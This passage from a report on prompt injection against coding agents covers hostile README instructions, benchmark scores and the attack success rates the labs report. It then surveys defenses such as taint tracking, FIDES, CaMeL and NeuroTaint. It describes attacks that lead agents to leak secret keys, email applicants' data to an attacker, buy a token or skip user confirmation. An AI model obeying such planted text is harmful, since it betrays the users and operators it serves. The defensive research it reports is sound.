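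In the two million READMEs, Nakibly and Babo found hidden text addressed to AI in 107 repositories, but attacks in only four. Those four were two repositories and a renamed copy of each, so there were only two distinct attack texts. One, added by the project's lead developer, told language models to buy a certain token. The other told coding agents to carry out a long setup without asking the user to confirm. An impatient maintainer might have written that without ill will. Nakibly and Babo count it because they define an attack by whom it harms, and here a visitor to the repository loses the chance to approve what the agent does.

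### What the README figure means for one project

Four repositories in two million is a rate of 2 per million. If a project has 1,000 packages, and each is a random draw from repositories like these, the chance that at least one has a hostile README is

1 − (1 − 0.000002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%

or about one project in 500. On that figure alone, a developer could reasonably decide that hostile READMEs are not worth much effort. But the calculation answers a narrower question than it seems to.

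Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, so their census would have missed the setup steps that Kao and colleagues planted in plain view in READMEs. The census also left out source code, commit messages and instruction files such as AGENTS.md.

The sample covered popular projects, but many of a project's 1,000 packages may be obscure dependencies of other packages. Nakibly and Babo partly checked this by scanning 250,000 READMEs from repositories created during one week in October 2026, and found no attacks. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per million (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 packages contains an attack would be 1.2% rather than 0.2%. A single scan can also miss an attack that lasts only a few hours.

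Attackers don't choose projects at random either. They have far more to gain from a cryptocurrency exchange than from the booking service, and may study the exchange's dependencies to find a way in. The average over all projects is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a valuable target.

The largest omission is malicious code, which can do harm without a model obeying it. In September 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that a worm called Shai-Hulud had compromised more than 500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. npm has roughly three million packages, so the incident affected about 1 in 6,000 of them, some 80 times the rate of hostile READMEs in the census. That count comes from one bad month and is not a yearly rate, and many of the packages would have been safe again after the poisoned versions were removed. SafeDep found Miasma's startup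 hooks in 123 repositories, about 30 times as many as had attacks in their READMEs. The hooks were in settings files, which the census did not examine.

For an ordinary project, malicious code from a dependency is probably a more common danger than a hostile sentence in a README. The sentence can still do harm, because an agent may have access that the dependency's code lacks. But a team with limited time should probably start by looking at what its packages can run.

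### Replaying the real attacks

Nakibly and Babo also tested whether current models would obey the 43 attacks from issues and pull requests. They gave each attack to five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, each set up as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The models could ask to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment, and the researchers recorded these requests without carrying them out. Each model saw every issue or pull request twice, once as posted and once without its hidden comments. The researchers counted a model as obeying only if it requested the unwanted action when the hidden comments were present and not when they were removed.

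The smallest and fastest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, obeyed 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only partly. It was most vulnerable to the eight attacks that tried to forge an agent's verdict, such as a decision to let an issue through. Four of these worked, compared with four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. The other four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never obeyed. As expected, no model took any of the unwanted actions when the hidden comments containing the instructions were removed. Removing comments would not stop the same instruction in visible text, and it would also delete the notes that projects write for their own agents.

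Small, fast models are cheap to run, which makes them a natural choice for an agent that reads every new issue. A company may therefore use its most vulnerable model on the text that strangers can most easily write.

The stronger Claude models sometimes avoided the attack by not doing the job. Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in 16. Some of these refusals had other causes, since Opus also gave no answer in six runs without the hidden comments. Giving no answer protects the project's secrets, but it might also let an outsider stop a sorting agent from handling an issue. The test allowed each model only one response, so the researchers judged multi-step attacks by their first step, and the models' instructions only approximated those of the real agents.

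### When the instruction is in a README

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, present a more systematic test in *IH-Benchmark*. "IH" stands for instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among the people and sources that give a model instructions. In the coding tests, a user asks an agent to analyze a repository, and the README it reads contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's task. The model passes if it doesn't follow that instruction, even if it stops work and warns the user.

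McCauley and colleagues also tested whether models still follow the rules in their system prompt when a user asks them not to. The table compares the two scores for some of the 37 models they tested.

| Model | Kept to the system prompt against the user (%) | Resisted the instruction in the README (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.6 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.3 | 97.9 |
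| GLM 5 | 92.2 | 87.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2 | 83.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 96.1 | 56.2 |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 96.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 64.5 | 1.0 |

The average README score across all 37 models was 69.2%. Grok 4.20 followed its system prompt more reliably than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it also followed the README in almost three quarters of the coding tests. A team choosing a model would miss this weakness if it tested only whether the model obeys its system prompt.

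Warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. In the tests with simulated agents, which covered retail and health support as well as coding, Grok 4.20 resisted 18.8% of the planted instructions with no warning and 89.6% with a detailed one. Qwen 3 235B resisted 9.4% and 11.5%. A developer can't assume that a warning about untrusted files will work with one model just because it worked with another.

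Models' resistance also depended on the kind of instruction. In the tests where a tool returned the hostile text, models resisted an order to close other people's support tickets 97.2% of the time, but resisted an order to misstate a detail from what they had read only 50.1% of the time. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that in coding tasks GPT-5.4 was most likely to carry out actions that looked like normal development work. In the booking service, an agent that would never delete the database might still repeat a false claim about how the date library handles midnight.

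An agent can resist a planted instruction and still finish the user's task. In a later edition of the study, McCauley and colleagues had a model grade 10,000 responses that had resisted a planted instruction, and it rated 79% of them as having fully completed the user's task. The benchmark's agents are fairly simple, though, and each scenario contains one bounded task. An hours-long session gives hostile text more chances to affect what the agent does.

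### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies also test their models against adaptive attackers, which adjust their messages after seeing what fails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes the company's tests of the model before its release in June. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts in each scenario.

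A rate like 0.41% can mean two very different things. It may be the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, in which case it already allows for a persistent attacker. But if it is the share of single attempts that worked, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 of them succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are harder than others, so the true figure on this second reading would be lower. The formula overstates the risk for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against it succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, but the measured success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%.

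In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. A model can therefore score zero in one setting and fail most of the time in another, so a company that quotes only the coding score gives a poor idea of what happens when the agent also uses a browser. The zero is hard to compare with the 2.09% for Opus 4.8, a later model, because Opus 4.8 may have been less resistant or Anthropic may have used a stronger attacker by then.

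Even a low success rate can matter when many agents read the same file, because an attacker only has to write the hostile instruction once. If 10,000 agents open the README of a popular library, and an instruction in it works 0.41% of the time, about 41 of them will carry it out.

### Why zero on a fixed test is not a limit

A fixed test uses a set of messages that its designers chose in advance. Let *s*(*m*) be the chance that a model obeys message *m*. For a test with *k* messages, the expected score is the average

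(*s*(*m*₁) + *s*(*m*₂) + … + *s*(*m*ₖ)) / *k*

An attacker needs only one message that works, so they look for the largest *s*(*m*) among all the messages they could write, not this average. Nearly all of those messages are outside the test, so a model could score zero on every test message and still obey some other message every time.

In a small test, a rate of zero is weak evidence even about messages of the same kind. Opus 5.5 obeyed none of 43 attacks, but its true rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 6.7% (again at 95% confidence). The real limit is somewhat higher, because eleven of the 43 attacks were the same bait issue, which one account filed in eleven of its own repositories.

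Experiments show that adaptive attacks can succeed where fixed ones fail. For example, Guo and colleagues' trained attacker got past GPT-5.4, which had resisted all the standard templates. The way an instruction is presented can alone affect whether models obey it. Across McCauley and colleagues' simulated agents, models resisted 84.7% of instructions simply added to the end of a file or other tool result, but only 73.1% of those in the most effective of four formats.

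An attacker with time and skill may succeed more often than a fixed message does. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. Opus 5 never carried out the planted action in Guo and colleagues' coding tests. The results are compatible because those tests used a fixed message, while Rehberger designed his attack for a particular product.

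Fixed tests are still useful because they are easy to repeat and show which models are plainly unsafe. A model that fails one will certainly fail against a better attacker. Adaptive tests come closer to measuring the real danger, but they too show only what one attacker achieved with a certain budget, so their results are a lower limit on what the best attacker could do. To get an upper limit, a developer needs some control outside the model, such as a harness that blocks a file from being sent out whatever the model has read.

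## Taint tracking and information-flow control

A harness can limit what an agent does without judging whether the text it has read is hostile, but it needs to know where the text came from. Taint tracking provides this information. The harness marks data as tainted if it comes from a source, which is any place where untrusted data enters the system, such as a downloaded README. It also marks anything derived from that data. Before the agent uses a sink, for example by running a command, the harness checks for the mark. Information-flow control is a more general technique that labels every piece of data. An integrity label records how trustworthy the data's sources are, and a confidentiality label records who may see the data.

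Ordinary permissions don't follow data in this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyzes a flaw in Claude Code that has since been fixed. Text hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and pass them to a network-testing command, which sent them out as part of an address lookup. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data, but not this one, which its developers had assumed was harmless. A check that followed the keys from their file to the command could have stopped the leak even though no one had foreseen that the command was a risk.

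### From military secrets to Perl

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) formalized the idea mathematically. Each file or variable belongs to a security class, such as secret or unclassified, and a flow relation defines whether information may move from one class to another. Denning was mainly concerned with leaks. A program that may read a secret file must not copy its contents into an unclassified one, even indirectly through other files.

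A year later, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, applied similar reasoning to sabotage. In one example, a critical logistics program depends on a library subroutine to find the best route, and many other people use that subroutine too. If the subroutine is less protected against tampering than the program, an attacker can sabotage the program by changing the subroutine.

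Biba gave programs and data integrity levels and proposed three policies for using them. The low-water mark policy is the closest to what agent builders now use. When a program *s* reads an object *o*, its level becomes

level(*s*) = min(level(*s*), level(*o*))

and from then on it may change only objects at or below that level. Biba proved that under this policy no chain of reads and writes, however long, can carry information from one object to another with a higher integrity level.

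Perl brought a simple version of taint tracking to everyday software. In its taint mode, a program may not use data from outside itself in a command that starts a shell or changes files, at least not by accident. All file input counts as outside data. In an example from the documentation, a line read from a file in the user's own home directory is tainted. Perl therefore gives no file special trust for being on the local disk, and marks its contents as tainted just as it would text that a stranger typed into a web form.

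Taint mode, however, treats the program itself as trusted. The documentation recommends it to programmers who trust their own code but not the people who will use it, and warns that it offers no protection against a malicious author. This division between trusted program and untrusted input suits a web form better than a repository, where the agent reads the date library's code as input and then runs the same code as a program.

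### The join rule

A tracking system needs a rule for labeling data that comes from several sources. Let T mean trusted and U untrusted, with T ⊑ U meaning that trusted data may flow into an untrusted place but not the other way round. If a program computes *f* from the inputs *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the label of the result is

L(*f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)) = L(*a*₁) ⊔ L(*a*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ L(*a*ₙ)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label at or above both. With only two labels, T (trusted) and U (untrusted), T ⊔ T is T, and any combination that includes U is U. So derived data takes the least trusted label among its inputs. Biba's rule is the same but takes the minimum, because Biba put the most trustworthy level at the top. A lattice is a set of labels in which any two have a join and a highest label at or below both.

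Denning justified the join by showing that other rules would be inconsistent. Suppose a program may not copy *a* into a file but may write *a* + *b* there. It could then copy *a* by setting *b* to zero, so the sum needs a label at least as strict as *a*'s. But if the program may copy *a* and *b* into the file separately, it could combine them there, so a label stricter than the join would add no protection.

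Labels can carry more detail than T and U. In one scheme, a label is the set of people who may have written the data, and the join is the union of those sets. The label on the time-zone warning in the booking service's test log would then contain the test program's developers, the date library's contributors and the customer who typed the booking's name. For confidentiality, a label is the set of people allowed to read the data, and the join is the intersection of those sets. If the hosting company is allowed to read the source code but not the bookings, it isn't allowed to read a log derived from both.

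The harness still has to determine what went into the log. *ActPlane* (2026) does this in the operating system, which passes labels along whenever a program reads or writes a file, starts another program or opens a network connection. A test run that had opened the library's files and the booking data would pass both labels to its output. This is safe when the harness can't tell who wrote which part of the log, but it is coarse, because even lines the test program wrote itself would carry the customer's label.

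### Copied text and changed decisions

Data can affect an action without appearing in it. Denning distinguished explicit flows, in which a program transfers data directly, from implicit flows, in which data determines whether some other step happens. In Denning's example, a program sets *b* to zero if *a* is zero. Anyone who knows that *b* was not zero beforehand can tell whether *a* is zero by checking *b* afterwards, even if the program left *b* unchanged, since that means *a* is not zero.

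Both kinds of flow occur in the booking service. If the agent copies a package name from the README into an install command, the flow is explicit. If the agent reads in the README that the new version stores dates differently, and so runs the team's own conversion script, the flow is implicit, because the command contains none of the README's words but the agent would not have run it without reading the README.

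A tracker that only looks for copied text will miss the conversion script. Similarly, when a program uses a tainted value to choose between two fixed strings, Perl treats the chosen string as untainted because neither string came from outside the program.

Implicit flows are even harder to control when they cause the agent not to act. If the README describes the midnight tests as unreliable, the agent may skip them, and there is no command for the harness to check.

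### How FIDES checks a tool call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied these rules to language-model agents in a Microsoft research system called FIDES. Its basic form attaches labels to every message and tool result, and keeps a running label for the whole context. A session goes as follows:

1. The system prompt and the user's request normally start out trusted, so the running label is T.
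2. The harness sends the context to the model and gives the model's reply the running label. It has to assume that every message may have influenced the reply, because nobody can reliably tell which ones did.
3. If the reply is a tool call, a policy engine checks its labels before the tool runs. A consequential action, such as a payment, needs the label T. If the call sends data out, everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it.
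4. If the call passes, the harness runs the tool. The result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.
5. The harness adds the result to the context and updates the running label.

If C is the running label and *r* is the new result, the update is

C ← C ⊔ L(*r*)

A tool call inherits the label of everything in the context, so this check covers both the conversion script and the copied package name, but it can't cover the skipped tests. Costa and colleagues also accept that someone who can see which tools an agent calls may infer a little about the secrets it has read. They considered a stricter guarantee that would prevent this, but it would forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

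The FIDES policy engine applies its rules to labels, not to the wording of the text, so rewording a malicious message doesn't help it get past the checks. This is an advantage over training a model to resist prompt injection, because a model that resists every attack in one test may still fail against a better attacker. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic GPT-4o agent without the checks, and none succeeded with them.

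That zero still depends on correct labels, which the researchers could get easily by marking as untrusted every kind of field that any attack in AgentDojo used. A developer with a real repository has no list of where the attacks will be.

### The booking session, labeled twice

Suppose a harness applies FIDES's basic rules to the booking service. Its policy treats every command as a consequential action, including installing a package and pushing code to the server. The agent may still edit files when its context is untrusted, because the developer can undo an edit. The table shows the session with two sets of labels.

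| Step | Every local file trusted | Repository content untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's request | Context trusted | Context trusted |
| Read AGENTS.md | Context trusted | Context untrusted |
| Run the tests | Allowed, log trusted | Blocked |
| Read the colleague's date code | Context trusted | Context untrusted |
| Read the date library's README | Context trusted | Context untrusted |
| Edit the date code | Allowed, new code trusted | Allowed, new code untrusted |
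| Install the time-zone package | Allowed | Blocked |
| Run the tests again | Allowed | Blocked |
| Commit and push | Allowed | Blocked |

If the harness trusts every local file, the session runs smoothly. The README's recommendation enters the context with the label T, and the join of any number of Ts is T, so the policy engine finds no taint and allows the agent to install the package. It would do the same if a stranger had changed the README to recommend a malicious package. The tracking works as designed, but the harness loses the information it needs when it labels strangers' text as trusted.

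If repository content is labeled untrusted, the README can't cause the agent to install anything. But the context also becomes untrusted once the agent reads AGENTS.md, so the harness blocks the first test run and the agent never sees the failure it was supposed to fix. In agents that load instruction files automatically, the context would become untrusted before the model produced any output. The developer wanted the agent to run the tests, but the label doesn't distinguish a test run the developer requested from one prompted by a file.

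Instead of blocking actions, the harness could let the session continue by asking the developer to approve every command. Claude Code users already accept most such prompts, and the new prompts would be even less informative because each would repeat the same warning about untrusted context. Under either set of labels, the harness treats a routine test run and a stranger's package alike.

### Label creep

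Label creep is the tendency of labels to spread until nearly everything is marked untrusted. The second run of the booking session is an extreme case because a single file was enough to cause it.

This problem dates back to the first integrity labels. In MITRE's report, Biba warned that under the low-water mark policy a program could "sabotage (inadvertently) its own processing" by reading something that left it unable to change the files it needed. The only remedy was to restart the program. Biba also considered lowering the label of each file that a less trusted program changed, and concluded that careless programs would lower everything to the lowest level in use. A coding agent likewise lowers the integrity of the colleague's source file if it edits the file while its context contains untrusted content.

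Ordinary programs can partly avoid label creep. Denning describes a machine, designed by J. S. Fenton, that applies a stricter label while a program is inside a branch that depends on secret data and restores the old label when the program leaves the branch. *Filament* (2026), which presents a flow-control system for Rust, explains that this works because later steps don't inherit the branch's label. An agent's harness can't restore the old label this way, because whatever the agent reads stays in its context and the harness can't show that it has stopped influencing the agent.

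*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) therefore concludes that, for now, a model's output must carry every label attached to its input. *APPA* (2026) formally proves that each new piece of data either leaves a session's label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. If the only labels are T and U, a session's label can change only once.

More accurate labels for individual files help less than one might hope. Let *q* be the share of files that are untrusted, and suppose that an agent reads *k* files at random. The chance that its context is still trusted afterwards is

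(1 − *q*)ᵏ

If one file in ten is untrusted, an agent has a 73% chance of keeping a trusted context after reading three files and about a 1.5% chance after reading 40. Real agents don't pick files at random, but a long session will usually include something untrusted, even in a well-kept project.

Another approach is to label each statement separately instead of using one label for the whole session. *AgentKernel* (2026) does this for the items in an agent's memory, and argues that a single session label is too restrictive for interactive agents. However, the system has to work out which sources support each item, and an attacker can write text that makes this difficult. If the system misses an untrusted source, it labels the item as more trustworthy than it is. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that labels on individual passages are easily lost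 because models paraphrase and combine what they read. A session label avoids these errors because it doesn't depend on separating the sources.

Designers can also slow label creep by dividing the work differently. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of agent systems and measured how much usefulness they lost because of the labels. The loss depended substantially on the size of the system and how it allocated tools, and some structural features had rank correlations with the loss of up to 0.96. But no design prevented the loss altogether. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels. For integrity labels this is endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat some data as more trustworthy than its label indicates.

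### Why coding suffers more than email or travel

Costa and colleagues measured how much label creep hinders an agent and found that the effect depends heavily on the kind of work. The table gives the share of tasks that the basic agent completed when not under attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right next action depends on what the agent reads.

| Setting | Completed without checks (%) | Completed with checks (%) | Next action depends on data (%) |
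|---|---|---|---|
| Office work, including email | 75.0 | 37.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 42.9 |

The checks didn't reduce completions of travel tasks, because many of these tasks use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted context. Completions of office tasks fell by half, but most of this loss is avoidable. If a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the request already determines both actions, so the harness can keep the emails' text away from the model that plans them. The full version of FIDES hides untrusted results from the planning model in this way, and it completed 59.0% of the office tasks with the checks on.

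The banking tasks are the closest to coding because many involve reading a file and following its instructions, as a coding agent does with AGENTS.md. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the requested payment. Even the full version of FIDES completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks.

AgentDojo has no coding tasks, but coding is likely to be worse. A developer who asks for a fix usually doesn't know what is wrong, so the agent can't decide what to do before it reads the code. It then reads far more than three emails, and what it reads at each step determines what it does next.

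A coding agent's tools also make taint tracking harder. A policy can safely let a travel agent search for hotels in an untrusted context if the search tool does nothing else. But a coding agent does much of its work through a shell, which can run the tests, delete the project or upload it. Even a command that only starts the tests runs whatever code they contain. A cautious policy therefore has to treat nearly every useful command as a sink. The agent also needs the results of its own edits, so its untrusted output soon returns as untrusted input.

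### Auditing the flows afterwards

A developer can let the agent finish and then work out which untrusted text influenced its actions, instead of blocking actions in advance. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that does this by recording a session's tool calls and memory operations as a graph. It then looks for evidence that text from an untrusted source affected each sink.

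NeuroTaint first looks for explicit flows. It adds a unique code to text from a source and checks whether the code appears in the sink's arguments. It also looks for copied fragments and passages with a similar meaning, which can catch a paraphrase. If it finds nothing, it tests for an implicit flow by replacing the untrusted text in the record with something neutral and asking a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. In the booking service, this test could link the README to the conversion script. However, the answer is only a model's opinion, and NeuroTaint uses the model's own estimate of its confidence.

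The system also saves labels with anything the agent stores in memory. If the agent saved a summary of a web page on Monday, the summary would still carry the page's label on Tuesday.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios that they built themselves, half of them with a real flow from source to sink. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real flows found):

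F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

NeuroTaint scored 0.928, with 13 missed flows and 16 false alarms. A baseline modeled on FIDES scored 0.522.

The gap is a poor measure of how much better NeuroTaint is than FIDES. The baseline's F1 was lower than the 0.667 that a detector would get by raising an alarm in all 400 scenarios (precision 0.5, recall 1). It raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which suggests that it didn't recognize their tools. FIDES's running label would mark any action that follows an untrusted read in the same session, so it would catch the implicit flows that the baseline often missed. On two existing benchmarks that score unsafe actions instead of flows, NeuroTaint and the baseline performed almost equally well.

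The two approaches make different mistakes. A running label raises many false alarms because it marks every action after an untrusted read, whether or not the text affected it. NeuroTaint raises far fewer, but it has to estimate whether the text influenced an action, and it sometimes misses that influence. In ten of its 13 misses, the agent had reworded the text repeatedly or reused it after a delay, both of which are common in long coding sessions.

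Finding an influence also doesn't show that it was harmful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced an action from what justifies it, and point out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. The README's explanation of midnight may well have influenced the booking fix, as it should have. A developer still has to judge whether each flow the audit finds is harmful.

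NeuroTaint's users define sources by listing tools, such as web search or email. A coding agent opens AGENTS.md, the colleague's code and the library's README with the same tool. Listing that tool makes everything in the project count as untrusted, but leaving it out means the audit misses the README. An audit after the session can also lead the developer to reverse a bad edit or remove a package, but it can't recall customer data that the agent has already sent.

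## How an agent can keep working after reading untrusted files

Because a running label blocks many ordinary actions, researchers have looked for ways to let an agent read untrusted text and keep working safely. Some designs control what the planning model sees or which labels its answers inherit. Others control what may leave the project, or fix the agent's permissions before it reads anything.

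### Hiding untrusted text in variables

Label creep starts when untrusted text enters the context, and the full version of FIDES keeps that text out. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The context stays trusted because the model hasn't read the text. The model can still pass the variable to another tool, and the harness fills in the contents when it makes the call.

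Suppose the developer asks the booking agent to send the date library's README to a colleague. The model can plan to read the file and send it without first seeing its contents. The policy can require the decision to send and the choice of recipient to come from trusted text, but allow the message body to be untrusted. A hostile README would then reach the colleague, but it couldn't change who receives the message or add another step.

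If the developer wants a summary instead, some model has to read the README. FIDES gives this job to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and stores its answer in another variable. Hostile text can corrupt the summary but can't affect the plan. If the planning model's next step depends on the text, it can request a narrow answer, such as yes or no, and read that. Costa and colleagues include the type of answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no derived from untrusted text but refuse a free-text answer from the same source.

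With policy checks on for both agents, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more AgentDojo tasks than the basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16 points more using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. The checks are still necessary, because 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES without them. The planning model can open a variable and read the hostile text, and without the checks nothing stops it from acting on that text.

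Working with hidden text is also harder for the model. GPT-4o completed 41% of the travel tasks with FIDES, compared with 73% for the basic agent under the same checks, partly because it used the variables incorrectly. The stronger o1 completed 68%, so the drop would probably be smaller with current models.

### Making the whole plan in advance

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps all tool results from the planning model, whatever their labels. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how it works:

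1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python that sets out the whole task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in the program's variables, which the privileged model doesn't see.
3. When the program needs to extract something from a text, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
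5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

The program fixes the control flow, which is the choice and order of actions. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add a new one.

The tags protect the data flow, meaning the values that pass from one step to the next. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, a program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. An attacker who can post in the channel could supply a different address. The program would run as planned and send the message to the attacker, unless a policy required the recipient's address to come from a trusted source.

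Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than simpler defenses, such as marking untrusted text, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". They extended AgentDojo to teams of agents, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. They set no data policies, so these figures reflect only the protection that fixed plans provide.

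CaMeL has done worse on other tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), it cut the success rate of newly generated attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. A filter that screened untrusted text before the agent read it let through 7.5% of the attacks and kept task completion at 90%. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL on its own set of tasks, with policies written for them, and agents completed only about 13%. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defenses, because the model has to write a whole program. How much CaMeL hinders an agent evidently depends on the tasks and on the policies people write for them.

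CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each using CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent and the agent that read the database both kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as part of its plan.

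The researchers fixed this by sending untrusted values between agents through a separate channel, which reduced the attack success rate to zero. The agents then completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The problem matters for coding agents because they often delegate work to sub-agents. If one sub-agent's summary of a test log becomes part of another's instructions, the second may follow a sentence planted in the log as if the developer had written it.

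### Can an agent fix code it hasn't read?

To fix the midnight bug, a program written in advance could run the tests, give the log and source code to a quarantined model, apply the patch it returns, and run the tests again. This might work for a simple bug. But if the fix required a database change, the program could make that change only if its author had included a branch for it.

The patch is also untrusted, because the quarantined model derived it from untrusted text. Hostile text can therefore still influence the patch, even though it can no longer change the plan. The second test run executes the patch, so a policy must either block that run, which leaves the agent unable to check its work, or let untrusted code run, preferably in a sandbox.

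*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) considers how to protect a software engineering agent in this way. In the paper's safest design, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with method names limited to, say, 30 characters. An instruction is unlikely to survive that conversion. But the agent also loses all explanations and examples, and the researchers accept that this makes it less useful. In the booking service, it would learn how to call the date library's functions but not how they treat midnight.

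Hiding text therefore works well for a dependency's documentation when the agent needs only a few facts from it, but badly for code the agent has to repair. A harness could hide the documentation and show the code, as FIDES does when their labels differ, but it would need labels that separate the team's files from those written by strangers.

### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Under the join rule, an answer takes the least trusted label in the context even if the file with that label didn't affect the answer. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping only the labels of inputs that did affect it.

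With only two labels, the method works as follows. The model first answers the request *x* using all the documents *C*, which gives an answer *y*. The system then checks how well the trusted documents alone, *C*ₜ, support the same answer. It treats the untrusted documents as unnecessary if

U(*y* | *x*, *C*) − U(*y* | *x*, *C*ₜ) ≤ λ

U is a score based on the probabilities the model assigns to the words of *y*, and λ is the largest drop in that score that the system accepts. If the drop is no larger than λ, the model runs again on the trusted documents alone, and the system returns the new answer with a trusted label. Otherwise, the original answer keeps its untrusted label.

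The second run makes the method safe because untrusted text can't affect a run that doesn't include it. If the influence check is wrong, or an attacker fools it, the answer may be worse, but an answer that depends on untrusted text still won't be labeled as trusted.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested this with two Llama-2 models on 40 short conversations in which an assistant used search tools. In one, a user asked how many people live in New York City, and the search returned two sources that gave a figure, one trusted and one untrusted. In 20 of the conversations, the answer could properly have been labeled trusted. The system labeled it trusted in 17 of these with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. On questions about news articles, it did so in only 57% of the possible cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger.

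Each answer needs extra model calls. Two labels require only a few, but with many labels the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also add distracting text that stops the system from raising the label, which makes the agent less useful without hijacking it.

In the booking service, this method would help when AGENTS.md and the colleague's code are enough to determine the next step, even though the README is also in the context. It wouldn't help the agent install the time-zone package, because that recommendation came from the README. Long sessions are harder still because the context includes the agent's own earlier outputs, many of which will have inherited an untrusted label. By step 40, removing everything untrusted might leave the model with too little of the session's history to continue. The experiments used much shorter conversations,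 so they don't show how often this would happen.

Newer methods measure influence in more detail. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much small changes to the model's internal representation of each passage would shift the probabilities of its output. But *Sightline* (2026) warns that any method that leaves out some inputs may miss a real influence, and that people can rely on such a method only if they know how often it misses one. Siddiqui and colleagues' second run avoids this problem because its safety doesn't depend on the estimate.

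### Recording origins and checking them at boundaries

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the model read everything and checks what the agent then tries to do. A gate in the harness checks calls that cross a boundary, for example by sending data outside the workspace. It checks separately whether somebody with authority has allowed the action and whether the data in the call may go to that destination. Both checks are done by ordinary code, without a language model.

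Permission can come only from the operator (the person or company that runs the agent) or from an approval that the harness itself recorded, so text can't grant it. By default, an approval covers one exact set of arguments, expires after 30 minutes and works at most three times. In one test, a planted file contained a claim that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. The gate still refused the refund when the operator's settings didn't allow the refund tool.

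To check the data, the gate records where text came from, using three origins:

- **Domain:** material from a source area that the operator has declared.
- **Session-external:** other material that arrived through a monitored channel, including files saved before the session began.
- **Agent-written:** files that the agent created or changed.

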